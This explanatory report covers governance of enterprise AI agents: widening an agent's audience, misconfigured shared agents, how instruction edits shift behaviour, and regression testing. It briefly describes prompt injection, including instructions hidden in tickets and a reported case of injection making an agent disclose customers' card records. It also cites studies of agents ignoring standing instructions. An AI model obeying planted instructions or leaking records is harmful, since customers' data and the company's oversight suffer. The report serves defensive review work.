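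Five runs a day per person is plausible for HR staff who answer benefits questions as their job, but not for other employees. If each of the 5,000 employees used the assistant once every 20 working days, there would be 250 runs a day and about one harmful error every 40 days. That is only two and a half times as many errors as when only HR staff used it, although the audience is 250 times as large. A reviewer should therefore ask for the expected number of runs as well as the number of people. OpenAI shows builders how many people have used an agent and how many times it has run, which they can use as a starting point for the estimate.

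The rate of harmful errors may also change, because it depends partly on who reads the answers. If an assistant gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 runs and HR staff catch nine out of ten mistakes, it causes harm once in 10,000 runs. Employees know less about leave policy. If they caught only half the mistakes, the assistant would cause harm once in 2,000 runs, even with the same accuracy. At 25,000 runs a day, that would mean 12.5 harmful errors instead of 2.5.

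New users also ask different questions. An HR adviser knows to mention that someone works part-time, while an employee may leave it out and get the figure for full-time staff. Some employees will ask about tax or a dispute with their manager. But the error rate could go down, because HR staff probably bring the assistant the hardest cases and many employees will only want to know how much leave they have left.

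Errors aren't really independent. If a policy page contains a mistake, everyone who asks about that policy may get the same wrong answer on the same day. With a larger audience, somebody is likely to notice the mistake and complain sooner, if the company gives employees an easy way to report it.

A fair assessment counts useful answers as well as errors, since both increase with the audience. HR advisers also make mistakes, so if the assistant is more accurate than they are, opening it to everyone could reduce the total harm. But the company still has to be able to correct the errors, and an HR team that can easily correct one case in 100 days may not cope with 12 a day.

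### Hostile users

A larger group is more likely to include someone who means harm. If one employee in 1,000 would misuse the assistant, and such people were spread evenly through the company, the chance that the users include at least one would be about 2% for 20 people and over 99% for 5,000. The real rate is unknown, and HR staff may be more trustworthy than average because the company already lets them handle confidential records.

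Opening the assistant to everyone also makes an existing weakness more useful to an attacker. Any employee can already hide an instruction in a ticket, but the live version replies only to HR, so the attacker wouldn't see what the assistant found. If the attacker can also use the assistant, the reply goes straight to them, even though the number of routes from data to exits stays the same.

A hostile user can type a request and rephrase it until it works, without needing a hidden instruction. Tenable, a security company, used prompt injection to make a Copilot Studio agent disclose several customers' records, including credit card information. The attacker may not be an employee, since a stolen password for the most junior account would be enough to reach an agent that everyone in the company can use.

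### What Microsoft found about over-shared agents

In February, Microsoft (2026) listed ten common misconfigurations that its security researchers had observed in organisations' agents. The first is sharing an agent with the whole organisation or with broad groups, the second is not requiring users to sign in, and the sixth is using the builder's credentials. Microsoft warns that people who don't know what a widely shared agent is for may trigger sensitive actions by accident, and that attackers with very little access could use the agent as a way in.

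Microsoft's main example is a help desk agent. Someone in the support team connects it to a company database through an MCP tool, then decides that users needn't sign in because only colleagues will use it. Microsoft says this simple agent has more than half of the ten problems and that security teams rarely get an alert when somebody creates one like it.

Microsoft doesn't say how many agents it examined, how many were over-shared or how often this led to harm. The research is good evidence that these mistakes happen in practice, but it can't show how common they are or whether a wide audience causes harm when the agent is otherwise well configured.

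But a company can count its own cases. Microsoft supplies ready-made searches for use in its Defender security product, including one for agents shared with the whole organisation and another for published agents that use the builder's credentials. Agents that appear in both results deserve attention first.

### Audience settings stored outside the version

A reviewer can compare two versions carefully and still miss a change of audience. In Copilot Studio, companies move an agent from development to testing and then to live use in a package called a solution. Microsoft's *Establish an application lifecycle management strategy* lists settings that the normal deployment of a solution doesn't cover, so that somebody has to set them afterwards:

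- sharing, both with users and with other builders
- the channels where people can reach the agent
- manual authentication settings
- security settings for the web channel

Two identical packages could produce an agent that 20 people use after signing in and one that 5,000 people use from a web page. Microsoft tells builders to configure user authentication again after they import an agent, and to publish it before they share it. Builders therefore set the audience after the step a reviewer is most likely to have approved.

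The package may not determine the agent's credentials either. *Control 4.14*, part of an unofficial governance framework for financial firms, explains that a solution contains references to connections, and the person importing it matches these to real connections in the new environment. The framework has that person complete a checklist that covers sharing and audience, and recommends that approvers decide on the audience before the agent goes live. Without such a step, someone could test an agent with a restricted account and then release it with one that has more access.

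Microsoft's *Share and manage agents* describes sharing in Microsoft 365 Copilot's Agent Builder as having "minimal governance" and no approval flows, while publishing may require approval. By default, all users can share an agent with the entire organisation through a link. An administrator can restrict this, but agents that people have already shared stay accessible until someone changes their settings. Topedia's *Copilot Agent Builder supports multiple agent owners and a redesigned sharing experience* reports that an agent can now have several owners, all with the same right to share it.

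Publishing through the Microsoft 365 admin center works better in this respect, because the administrator chooses the users or groups as part of approving the agent.

Several settings together determine who can use an OpenAI workspace agent. One person can have access through a personal invitation, two different groups and workspace-wide sharing at the same time, and removing one of these leaves the others in place. The people who manage group membership may not manage the agent. To find out who can use the agent, a reviewer needs a current, dated list of people drawn from all of these sources.

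### When a wider audience should need approval

Audience size alone is a poor test of risk. An agent that uses each person's own account to answer 5,000 people from public policy pages may be safer than one that lets 30 people search through the payroll manager's account. Under Glean's audience-based thresholds, the first would count as more serious. A better rule would require approval when new users can use the agent to reach something they can't open themselves, or when the expected number of runs rises sharply, say tenfold.

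Companies that require approval for every new version of an agent need to treat a change in sharing as a new version. Otherwise, the largest change an agent undergoes could happen without a review. Companies that require approval only when an agent gains wider reach or power could judge a change of audience by what the new users could access indirectly through the agent and how often it is expected to run.

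Gradual release suits this kind of change because it limits the number of errors while the company learns what new users ask. But the first group has to resemble the people who come later. Fifty volunteers from HR and finance would reveal little about how night-shift workers phrase their questions. Controls on actions can prevent indirect access if they check every read against the access rights of the person asking, but they can't stop an employee from believing a wrong answer.

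A company could test how much the audience matters by opening an agent to a few randomly chosen departments without changing its configuration. In half of them, the agent would use a shared connection to harmless test records that normally only HR can open. In the other half, it would use each person's own account. Reviewers would then read equal samples of conversations from HR and the new users, and count wrong answers, attempts at misuse and answers containing information the person asking couldn't have opened.

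If wrong answers were equally common per run in every group of users, a wider audience would increase the risk only by adding runs, and a limit on runs would be enough. If wrong answers were more common among new users, even when they used their own accounts, the kind of user would matter too. Finding out which is true would require large samples, because at one wrong answer in 1,000 runs, reading 10,000 conversations would turn up only about ten.

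## How far a reader can predict the effect of changed instructions

Reviewers can check lists to see whether an agent has a new tool, data source or group of users. When a builder only rewrites the instructions, those lists stay the same, so reviewers have to compare the old and new text and work out what the agent will do differently. The evidence suggests that they can do this for some edits but are close to guessing for others.

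Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers and can pay refunds of up to 1,000 euros. One of its instructions is "Escalate refunds above 100 euros", which means passing them to an employee. The builder thinks this sends employees too many obvious cases and changes the instruction to "Escalate refunds when necessary". The tools, data sources, credentials, approval settings and audience stay the same.

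| Request | "Escalate refunds above 100 euros" | "Escalate refunds when necessary" |
|---|---|---|
| 40 euros for a broken mug, with a photo | Pays | Almost certainly pays |
| 90 euros, the customer's third refund this month | Pays | May escalate |
| 140 euros for a late parcel, from an angry customer | Escalates | May pay |
| 900 euros for a sofa that "never arrived" | Escalates | Probably escalates, unless the customer is persuasive |

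Under the new rule, the model decides in each conversation which refunds an employee should see, a decision that used to belong to whoever set the limit. The customer can try to influence the model. If the shop gets 300 requests a month for more than 100 euros, averaging 250 euros, the model could approve up to 75,000 euros a month in refunds that used to wait for an employee.

The edit might still be good, because the agent may now catch a suspicious 90-euro refund that it used to pay. A careful reader can see that the decision has moved from a manager to the model, but can't predict which refunds the model will pay.

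The effect of a changed instruction depends partly on the sentences the builder left alone. Suppose the instructions also say "Settle each request in one conversation if you can". This line had little bearing on a 140-euro refund while the limit was explicit, but now it is the best clue the model has to what "necessary" means.

### Behaviour that no instruction mentions

The refund agent may also do useful things that its instructions don't mention, such as checking whether the customer has already had a refund for the same order. If an edit stops the agent from checking this, the comparison will show no deleted line.

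Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how much behaviour depends on such defaults. They drew up 60 requirements that developers might plausibly have, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each main prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements, but the researchers checked the answers against all 20, using scripts or a second model. The second model's verdicts matched human judgment 95.6% of the time.

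In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did much better with format requirements, such as opening with a summary, than with conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather when it matters. A builder can therefore leave a requirement out, see the agent meet it in every trial, and never learn that this behaviour depends on the model's defaults.

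These defaults were fragile. When Yang and colleagues replaced a model with a newer version from the same family, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements dropped by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated requirements. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce answers that were easy to skim.

Models' compliance with unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as their compliance with stated ones. So when a builder edits some lines of a prompt, the agent may also change in ways that neither the old lines nor the new ones mention.

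The effect of deleting an instruction is also hard to predict. When requirements from developers' existing prompts were left out of the prompt, the models still met 65.2% of them. Many lines in real instructions are therefore probably redundant, but a reviewer can't tell which ones by reading them. If a builder deletes "Start with a short summary" and "Warn about bad weather", the agent may well keep writing the summaries but may stop giving the warnings.

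The models in this study, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and several versions of Llama 3, are now well out of date. The stronger ones guessed more of the unstated requirements, so today's models may guess more still. That wouldn't necessarily mean their guesses stay the same when a prompt changes. An agent that meets more requirements by default also has more behaviour that its instructions don't record.

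### What happens when a builder adds a concrete rule

The effects of some edits are much easier to predict. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how people revise skills, an agent's reusable instruction files. They compared the first and last versions of 2,608 skills from public code repositories. In 55% of the skills, the last version had gained or lost a firm rule, a conditional rule or a numbered step. Just 14% changed only in their prose.

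The researchers then selected added rules that named a specific command, file path or identifier. For each rule, a model wrote a realistic request that required the rule but did not mention it. Other models answered the request with the old and new versions of the skill, and a program checked whether the answers contained the required text. For example, one skill for organising notes had gained a rule to read a certain index file first. None of the 80 answers from 16 models named that file with the old version, compared with 43 with the new version.

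Across 300 such requests, 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, followed the added rule in about 66% of answers, up from about 25% with the old skill. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 41 percentage points, with individual models gaining between 34 and 45. Five closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gained about as much on a smaller set of requests.

If a builder adds "run this command before you answer", a reader can expect the agent to run the command considerably more often, whichever model it uses. Removing a rule lowered compliance with it by 0.27 to 0.33 on the eight models tested.

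A reader can refine the prediction by checking whether the command or path is new to the skill. When it was new, compliance rose by 0.51 to 0.66, depending on the model. When the old version already mentioned it, compliance was already high and rose by only 0.08. Naming a command raised compliance less than stating a rule about it, and adding unrelated text of the same length as the revision had no detectable effect.

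Even so, by the program's count, the models did not follow the new rule in about a third of the answers. Human judges found a somewhat larger gain, because the program missed answers that followed a rule using different wording. Compliance improved in 58% of the combinations of rule and model, fell in 5% and showed no detectable change in the rest. Among 55 rules that did not improve compliance for most models, the models already followed 27 without being told and did not follow the other 28 even when told. A reader who saw only the text of the rules would have trouble telling the two groups apart.

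The refund rule also differs from the rules that Wang and colleagues tested. Their method kept only 17% of the candidate rules and dropped a disproportionate share of prohibitions and conditional rules because a program can't easily check them. "Escalate when necessary" is conditional and doesn't specify anything a program could search for. The tested models also answered without a reasoning stage, and models that reason first may follow rules differently.

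### Whether the agent reads the rule and acts on it

In those tests, the model received the full text of the skill, whereas an agent in use normally sees only the description until it decides to open the file. Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of this difference by having four agents carry out 80 programming tasks in a sandbox. When the agents received the full text, they took the required action 23 percentage points more often with the new version than with the old one. When they had to open the file themselves, the gain was 12 points.

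The average combines very different results across models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 19 points either way, while the three open models kept only about 38% of their gain. Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5-27B opened the new skill in nearly nine out of ten runs, but the sandbox showed only the beginning and end of long files, so the added rule appeared in only about 70% of those readings. When the rule appeared, Sonnet acted on it 88% of the time and Qwen 61%.

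A rule in a skill can fail because the agent never opens the file, the product cuts the text short, or the model reads the rule but doesn't follow it. Suppose the shop keeps its refund limit in a skill described as "How to process returned goods". A customer whose parcel never arrived has nothing to return, so the agent might not open that skill. A reviewer should read a skill's description as carefully as its rules and find out how much of a long file the product passes to the model.

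Agents also do not always follow rules that they load automatically. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked changes that coding agents had made in real software projects against the projects' standing instructions. Average compliance was 59.8% across the 2,053 instructions that could be checked. Few instructions were near that average, since the agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant change and 37.3% in none.

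The evidence for any one instruction is thin, since the typical instruction had only three relevant changes. The checking scripts were also imperfect. The researchers judged that 71.3% of a sample of 94 scripts tested the instruction correctly. But among instructions with at least five relevant changes, agents still followed 86.2% either always or never. An existing rule may therefore have no effect, yet look the same to a reader as one that works. This matters when a reviewer accepts a risky edit because another instruction seems to limit the risk.

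How often an agent follows even an unambiguous rule also depends on the task. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told the agent Claude Code to begin each function, a small unit of a program, with a fixed comment. Without the rule, it never wrote the comment. With the rule, it complied for 84.4% of functions when it built a button and for 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell by about 5.6% with each further function in a session. However, this pattern varied by task, and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis. If the refund agent behaves similarly, it might follow a rule less reliably in long conversations than in short ones.

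### How new lines affect old ones

Instructions tend to get longer, because the easiest way to correct a mistake is to add a line. Yang and colleagues found that each addition can make a model less likely to follow the others. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 requirements the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some of the requirements conflicted, but the models met others less often for no reason a reader could see. For instance, GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

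Newer models still have trouble following long lists of rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on sets of 10 to 160 simple rules, such as word counts and required words. By 80 rules, no model produced an answer that satisfied every rule.

That measure is stricter than the average Yang and colleagues used. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time and its lapses are independent, the chance that it follows all 80 is 0.95 to the power of 80, or about 1.7%. Eliav's result is compatible with a model that follows nearly every rule and breaks a different one each time. A reviewer of long instructions can expect the model to follow most of them in a given answer, but can't assume it will follow any particular one.

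The kind of rule may also matter. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, surveys earlier experiments on instruction load. In one of them, models had to follow rules about form while they worked on a demanding task. Compliance fell most, by up to 50%, for requirements that applied to the end of an answer, and hardly fell for prohibitions. An agent may therefore follow "Never promise a refund date" more reliably than "End with the case number", although the two look equally firm.

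New requirements can also make an agent worse at its original task. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) started with mathematics, question answering and coding tasks that a model had already solved. They took five features of the model's own successful answer, such as its length and method, and added them to the task as requirements. Although its earlier answers had met all five requirements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 now solved only 91.4% of the tasks, and many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved between 65% and 82%.

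Some of this loss is unrelated to the added requirements. When Qi and colleagues rephrased the mathematics tasks at greater length, six of the smaller models failed 2% to 7% of the tasks they had solved before, compared with 9% to 14% with the five requirements. The requirements therefore had a real effect, but a smaller one than the headline figures suggest. The first few requirements caused most of the drop, after which performance levelled off. Anthropic saw a similar effect when a word limit in its coding agent's instructions lowered the quality of the code.

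Other experiments found that lines of instructions hardly affected one another. Wang and colleagues looked at 154 rules that stayed the same while a revision changed only the prose or examples around them. Compliance with these rules moved by only 0.017 on average across four models. McMillan varied the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule about comments from the top to the bottom, and spread the text over several files. None of these changes made a detectable difference.

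McMillan added a second file that told the agent not to put such comments inside functions. Compliance was 63.7% without the contradiction and 64.1% with it, although most reviewers would expect the contradiction to reduce compliance.

These results are easier to reconcile if lines interfere mainly when they set competing requirements for the same answer. Extra background would then do little harm, while a 20th requirement for the same email might make the agent miss one of the other 19. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the shop's builder could rewrite the paragraph about the company's history without much risk to the refund limit, but should be more careful about adding another rule on handling refunds.

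### The same words on another model

The effect of a concrete rule seems to depend fairly little on the model. Wang and colleagues found that an added rule produced similar gains in older and newer models from the same families. Broader advice about how to work transfers less well. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed about 20,000 prompt revisions made by automatic tools, across five models and several types of reasoning task. Revisions that helped on one task often failed to help on another, and this was still true when the model changed.

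Telling a model to monitor its own reasoning was associated with a gain of about 6 percentage points on tasks that involve following a sequence of steps, but the estimates were slightly negative on most other types of task. The evidence is only suggestive, because Gong and Wen observed revisions instead of assigning them at random, and only two of their 60 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Still, it is a reason not to approve a sentence such as "Think carefully about each step" merely because it sounds harmless.

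The effect of moving instructions can also be hard to predict. When Eliav moved a list of 160 rules from the system prompt into the user's message, compliance improved on two models, got worse on two and stayed the same on one. A reviewer who knew that the move had helped on one model could not have predicted its effect on another.

Rewording alone can change how well a model performs a task. Kutomanov describes a test that gives a model credit for a task only if it succeeds on several close variants, some of them simple paraphrases. Even GPT-5, the most robust model in that test, scored 18.3% lower than on the usual version.

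Edits can have an effect even when the words stay the same. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) tested ten variants of an agent's instructions that differed only in the spaces and line breaks in one part. The scores of two small models changed by −1.7 to +4.2 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and −0.4 to +1.7 for Qwen3-4B. Larger models may vary less, but a two-point improvement reported after a rewrite may reflect only this kind of variation. Review tools should also show invisible characters, because the model receives them too.

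### How well people predict behaviour

All of this makes prediction look difficult, but it doesn't measure how well people predict. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration to LLM Behavioral Drift* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) comes closest to measuring that. The researchers recruited 246 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person read a chatbot's system prompt and predicted how strongly the chatbot would show six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. They then chatted with it for ten minutes and rated it again.

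The predictions were poor, with a typical error of between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about a third of the scale. Talking to the chatbot did not help. The average error rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.63 after it for a prompt that described an ordinary assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for one that invited role play. People who did this twice without extra information became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, but no more accurate.

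This study is limited evidence about reviewers, because its participants were members of the public with no experience of the agent and nothing at stake. It used only two system prompts, both describing a personality, and one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Participants did not compare an old and a new version of a prompt or predict what an edit would do. Whether an agent will be sycophantic is also a vaguer question than whether it will pay a 140-euro refund.

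The standard used to judge the ratings is also debatable. Karny and colleagues compared them with scores calculated from the model's internal activity, reasoning that a model may have a disposition its words do not reveal. One participant found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy, while its internal score was negative throughout. The researchers count this as the largest possible error. A company that mainly cares how its agent treats customers might consider the participant's rating reasonable.

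The most useful finding for reviewers is probably that, in this experiment, people's confidence was a poor guide to how the agent would behave. A builder may feel sure of how the new version behaves after chatting with it for ten minutes, but a reviewer should give little weight to "I tried it and it seems fine" unless the builder can say which requests they tried and how often.

### What this means for the four views

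Requiring approval for every version of an agent's instructions makes sense to the extent that readers can judge the changes. A reader can spot a deleted prohibition, a new command, or a fixed limit that has become a matter of judgment, and can usually predict the direction in which a concrete rule will push the agent. But readers can't reliably predict how often the agent will comply, which unstated habits will disappear, or whether a change of tone will affect the work. When an edit raises these questions, approval based on reading alone provides little assurance, and the reviewer should ask to see both versions answer the same requests.

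If only changes that widen an agent's reach or power need approval, the refund edit would go through without it, and so would the benefits assistant's new sentence about disputes. A company that prefers this policy could also require approval for edits that change who makes a decision. Signs of such an edit include a deleted number, or a condition replaced by a word such as "necessary", "appropriate" or "reasonable". This added requirement would miss some harmful edits, but it would catch the refund edit and still let builders correct spelling and add explanations without approval.

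The evidence most supports testing, because many of the effects depend on things outside the changed text. To test the refund edit, the builder could send both versions the same requests for 80, 100, 120 and 300 euros, some polite and some angry, and repeat each one 20 times. The tests should use the live model and load skills as the product does. They should also cover behaviour that the edit was not meant to change. Yang and colleagues recommend listing everything the agent should do, whether or not the instructions mention it, and checking the whole list whenever the prompt or the model changes.

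Controls on actions can reduce how much depends on the instructions. If an approval setting holds every refund above 100 euros until an employee approves it, a builder can rewrite the instructions without letting the agent issue larger refunds on its own. The setting doesn't protect a customer whom the agent wrongly talks out of a refund.

An experiment could show directly how much a reader's judgment is worth. Researchers would take pairs of real instructions from before and after an edit, such as those that Wang and colleagues collected, and run both versions many times on the same requests. Reviewers would see the old version's results and the edited text, and predict how often the new version would take a given action. For each edit, their score would be:

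1 − (error of the reviewer's prediction ÷ error of assuming that nothing changed)

Suppose the old refund agent escalated every 140-euro request and the new one escalates 30% of them. A reviewer who predicts 50% is off by 20 percentage points, and someone who assumes no change is off by 70, so the reviewer scores 1 − 20/70, or about 0.71. A score of zero would mean that reading the edit had not improved the prediction. Edits that don't change behaviour would need a separate count of false alarms, because the formula would divide by zero.

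The researchers should score predictions about concrete rules separately from those about vague ones, and give a second group of reviewers ten sample answers from each version along with the text. If reviewers scored high on concrete rules and near zero on vague ones, companies could rely on reading for concrete rules and require tests for vague ones. If the sample answers raised scores a great deal, the easiest way to improve a review screen might be to show a few answers beside the changed words.

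## Whether tests catch what readers miss

The builder can check the change to "Escalate refunds when necessary" with a regression test, by running the old and new instructions on the same requests and counting the refunds. The test works only if it includes the right requests and runs them enough times.

### How a regression test works

In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a task is a single test with a defined input and criteria for success, and a trial is one attempt at it. A grader scores the result, and may be ordinary code, a second model or a person. For the refund agent, a regression test might go like this:

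1. The builder collects 20 to 50 tasks, mostly from real requests that went wrong. Some should end in a refund and others should not, because an agent could pass a one-sided test by escalating everything.
2. The builder runs the live and pending versions 20 times each on every task, in a copy of the shop's systems. Every trial starts from the same data.
3. Graders check the outcome and the tool calls. The outcome is what the payment records contain at the end, whatever the agent told the customer. The tool calls show how the agent got there, for example whether it looked up earlier refunds before paying.
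4. The builder compares the versions task by task and reads the full record of some trials where they differ.
5. The pending version goes ahead if it meets a threshold that the team set before seeing the results.

Suppose five of the tasks gave these results:

| Request | Correct result | Live version correct | Pending version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 euros for a broken mug, with a photo | Pay | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
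| 90 euros for an order the shop has already refunded | Check earlier refunds, then refuse | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| 120 euros for a late parcel, polite customer | Escalate | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 120 euros for a late parcel, angry customer | Escalate | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 300 euros for a parcel that "never arrived" | Escalate | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The two rows for 120 euros leave little doubt that the edit changed the agent and that angry customers now get money more easily. The difference between 19 and 18 is meaningless, and even the difference between 20 and 17 could be due to chance.

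The "correct result" column takes the most thought. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If two managers at the shop disagree about the 120-euro parcel, they learn before running any tests that "necessary" is too vague.

A team can also run the tests automatically whenever somebody edits the agent. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* gives an invented example in which a builder at an insurer shortens an agent's instructions and drops a line that forbids logging the contents of requests and responses. The line looks redundant because other safeguards keep data tagged as personal out of the logs. In the test, the agent logs a whole response, including an untagged note with a customer's name and phone number. One check fails, and the builder has to restore the line. A reader could easily have approved the deletion. The test catches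 it, but only because somebody had already written a check for response contents.

In the insurer's example, every test has to pass. That threshold suits a rule such as "never pay more than 100 euros alone", but it can block harmless edits if the agent's results vary from run to run. An unchanged agent that passes each of 50 tasks 99% of the time would pass all 50 only about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). A team could allow no failures on a few critical tasks and set a lower pass rate for the rest.

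### A harmful line that passed its tests

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company adjusted Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to suit Claude Opus 4.7 in the weeks before the model's release. Because Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final replies to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

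The team tested the line for several weeks, found no regression in the evaluations it ran, and released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026. The company was already investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse, and as part of that investigation staff ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the system prompt. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and the company removed the line in its April 20 release.

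In a line-by-line ablation, the tester deletes one line from a copy of the instructions, runs both versions on the same tasks, and takes the difference in results as the effect of that line. Ablation can miss effects that depend on more than one line. If two lines each cause the same harm, deleting either one alone changes nothing. Testing every pair is rarely practical, because a 40-line prompt has 780 pairs.

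A careful reader might have noticed that the exception for detailed tasks covered only final replies, so the 25-word limit had no exception. But even that reader would have struggled to predict that the agent would write worse code, let alone by how much. Anthropic does not give the number of runs behind the 3% figure, though chance is a less likely explanation because two models showed the same drop.

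Two other changes had caused complaints. On March 4, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, and the team accepted the tradeoff. Users preferred the better results, so the company reversed the change on April 7. The tests could not measure how much users would mind the drop in quality.

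The other change, on March 26, contained a bug in ordinary code. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug went undetected through several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10.

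Anthropic later reran its AI code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but missed it with Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug, which the company already knew about, and it did not measure false alarms.

The company then announced tighter controls on changes to Claude Code's system prompt:

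- Every change will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model.
- Staff will continue the line-removal tests and have new tools for reviewing and auditing prompt changes.
- Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make the agent less capable will also get a soak period (a trial in use before wider release), a broader set of evaluations and a gradual rollout.

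More employees will also use the exact public version. These controls combine closer reading, more testing and slower release, so Anthropic did not conclude from its failure that any one of them was enough.

### How many runs a test needs

A small drop is hard to tell from chance. Suppose the live version succeeds in 80% of runs and the pending version in 77%. If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, the number of runs each needs is

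n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. The result is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1771) ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,940 runs per version.

| Success falls from 80% to | Runs needed per version |
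|---|---|
| 60% | about 80 |
| 70% | about 290 |
| 77% | about 2,940 |
| 79% | about 25,600 |

A team that only wants to detect drops can use a one-sided test, which needs about 2,320 runs for the 77% case. With either a one-sided or a two-sided test, running 50 tasks once each can reveal a very large drop but not one of 3 points.

Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number, because neither version can look worse merely by drawing harder tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons generally, since they make a test more powerful at no cost. The term in square brackets becomes

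p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' results on the same task. If ρ is 0.5, the test needs about 1,470 tasks, with one run of each version per task. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that pairing typically cut the required number by a factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns against a common shortcut, multiplying the output of an ordinary sample-size calculator by 1 − ρ. In one example this gave 515 tasks, when the right answer was 1,028.

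Two versions of one agent tend to find the same tasks hard, which raises the correlation between their scores, but random variation between runs lowers it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. With no change to the agent, its lowest and highest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove deliberate randomness from the model's output. A builder who runs each version once could see a drop of 3 points even if the edit had no effect.

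Averaging a few runs can still make the weaker agent look better. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents that used the same model, and the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible comparisons based on three runs each.

Repeating tests also can't replace testing a variety of tasks. One agent in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues succeeded in 63.5% of runs. If all tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved about 10% of them five times in a row, but it solved 49.1%. It solved many tasks almost every time and others almost never. Running a few of those tasks thousands of times would measure the agent's success rate on them precisely, but wouldn't show how it handles other requests.

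Ablations require a separate test for each line. Testing 40 lines at the 5% significance level would produce about two false alarms even if no line mattered, so a team should repeat the test on any line that looks harmful before deleting it.

### Making tests cheaper

The cost of these runs depends mostly on how long each one takes. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that short test tasks cost about $0.003 per run, while a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15. Running two versions 2,940 times each would cost about $17 for the short tasks and at least $29,400 for the complex ones. Thorough testing is therefore easier to afford for a benefits assistant that answers short questions than for an agent that works for hours.

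AgentAssay uses sequential testing to reduce the number of runs, updating the evidence after each run and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. It can also return "inconclusive". For example, 45 successes in 50 runs do not establish that an agent meets an 85% threshold, but 180 in 200 do.

Bhardwaj tested the cheaper methods on four models with small shopping, customer support and coding tasks. Sequential testing stopped after 22 runs instead of 100. But the agents passed every run, and Bhardwaj had not introduced any regressions. The result therefore shows only how quickly the method clears an agent that never fails. The experiment did not test whether the method would catch an agent that had become worse.

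AgentAssay also describes each run by features such as its tools, steps and length, and looks for shifts in them. This method detected changes in behaviour with 86% power, while pass-or-fail tests detected none. No agent had started to fail, so such a shift is a reason to read some transcripts but does not prove harm. The advertised saving of 100% comes from analysing old recordings without new runs, which is impossible for a pending version that has never run. A team can still reuse recordings of the live version and pay only for runs of the pending one.

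Another way to save money is to choose tests according to what the change seems to affect. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups tests on which the old version behaved similarly. It runs one to four tests from each group on the new version, compares the logs, and ranks the groups by how likely it is that performance on them has become worse. The team can then spend the rest of its budget on the highest-ranked groups.

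The researchers tested this on an open-source coding agent, using 500 software problems, two prompt changes and two model changes. The ranking was 8% to 49% better than a random order on their measure of how early the worsened groups appeared. It is therefore useful for deciding which groups to check first, but not for declaring the others safe.

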